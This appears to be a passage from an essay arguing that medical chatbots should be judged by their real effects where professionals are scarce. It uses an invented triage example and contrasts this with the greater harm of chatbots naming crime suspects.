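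Someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic or can't afford a lawyer may have nobody to verify a chatbot's answer with, and their only alternative to the chatbot may be a web search or nothing. A rule that a licensed professional must review every answer would protect them only by denying them the answer. The FDA also supports wider access to decision software for patients, if it is safe and effective.

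An invented example shows how much the alternative to a chatbot matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people with a symptom need hospital treatment. Doctors would send 45 of them to hospital, a chatbot would send 35, and 15 would go if they had no advice. Replacing doctors with the chatbot in a city where everyone can see a doctor would leave 10 more patients untreated. Introducing it in a region without doctors would get 20 more patients treated. If it also sent 100 healthy people there on a long journey to hospital, many people might accept those five wasted journeys for each extra patient treated.

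The figures for the chatbot would have to come from patients using it, because members of the public do worse with chatbots than the chatbots do alone. Some errors are also more harmful where doctors are scarce, because a patient in a remote village may spend months following a wrong diagnosis that a city doctor could correct the next day. This is a reason to judge a medical chatbot by its effects where people will use it, and to keep answers about when to seek urgent help available even where a developer restricts diagnosis.

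The argument from access is much weaker for questions about suspects. A patient who relies on a doubtful diagnosis usually takes the risk herself and may have no better option. When a chatbot names someone as a murderer, the risk falls on that person, who didn't ask the question and can't correct the answer before others read it. The person who asked seldom loses anything by waiting for the police or a court.
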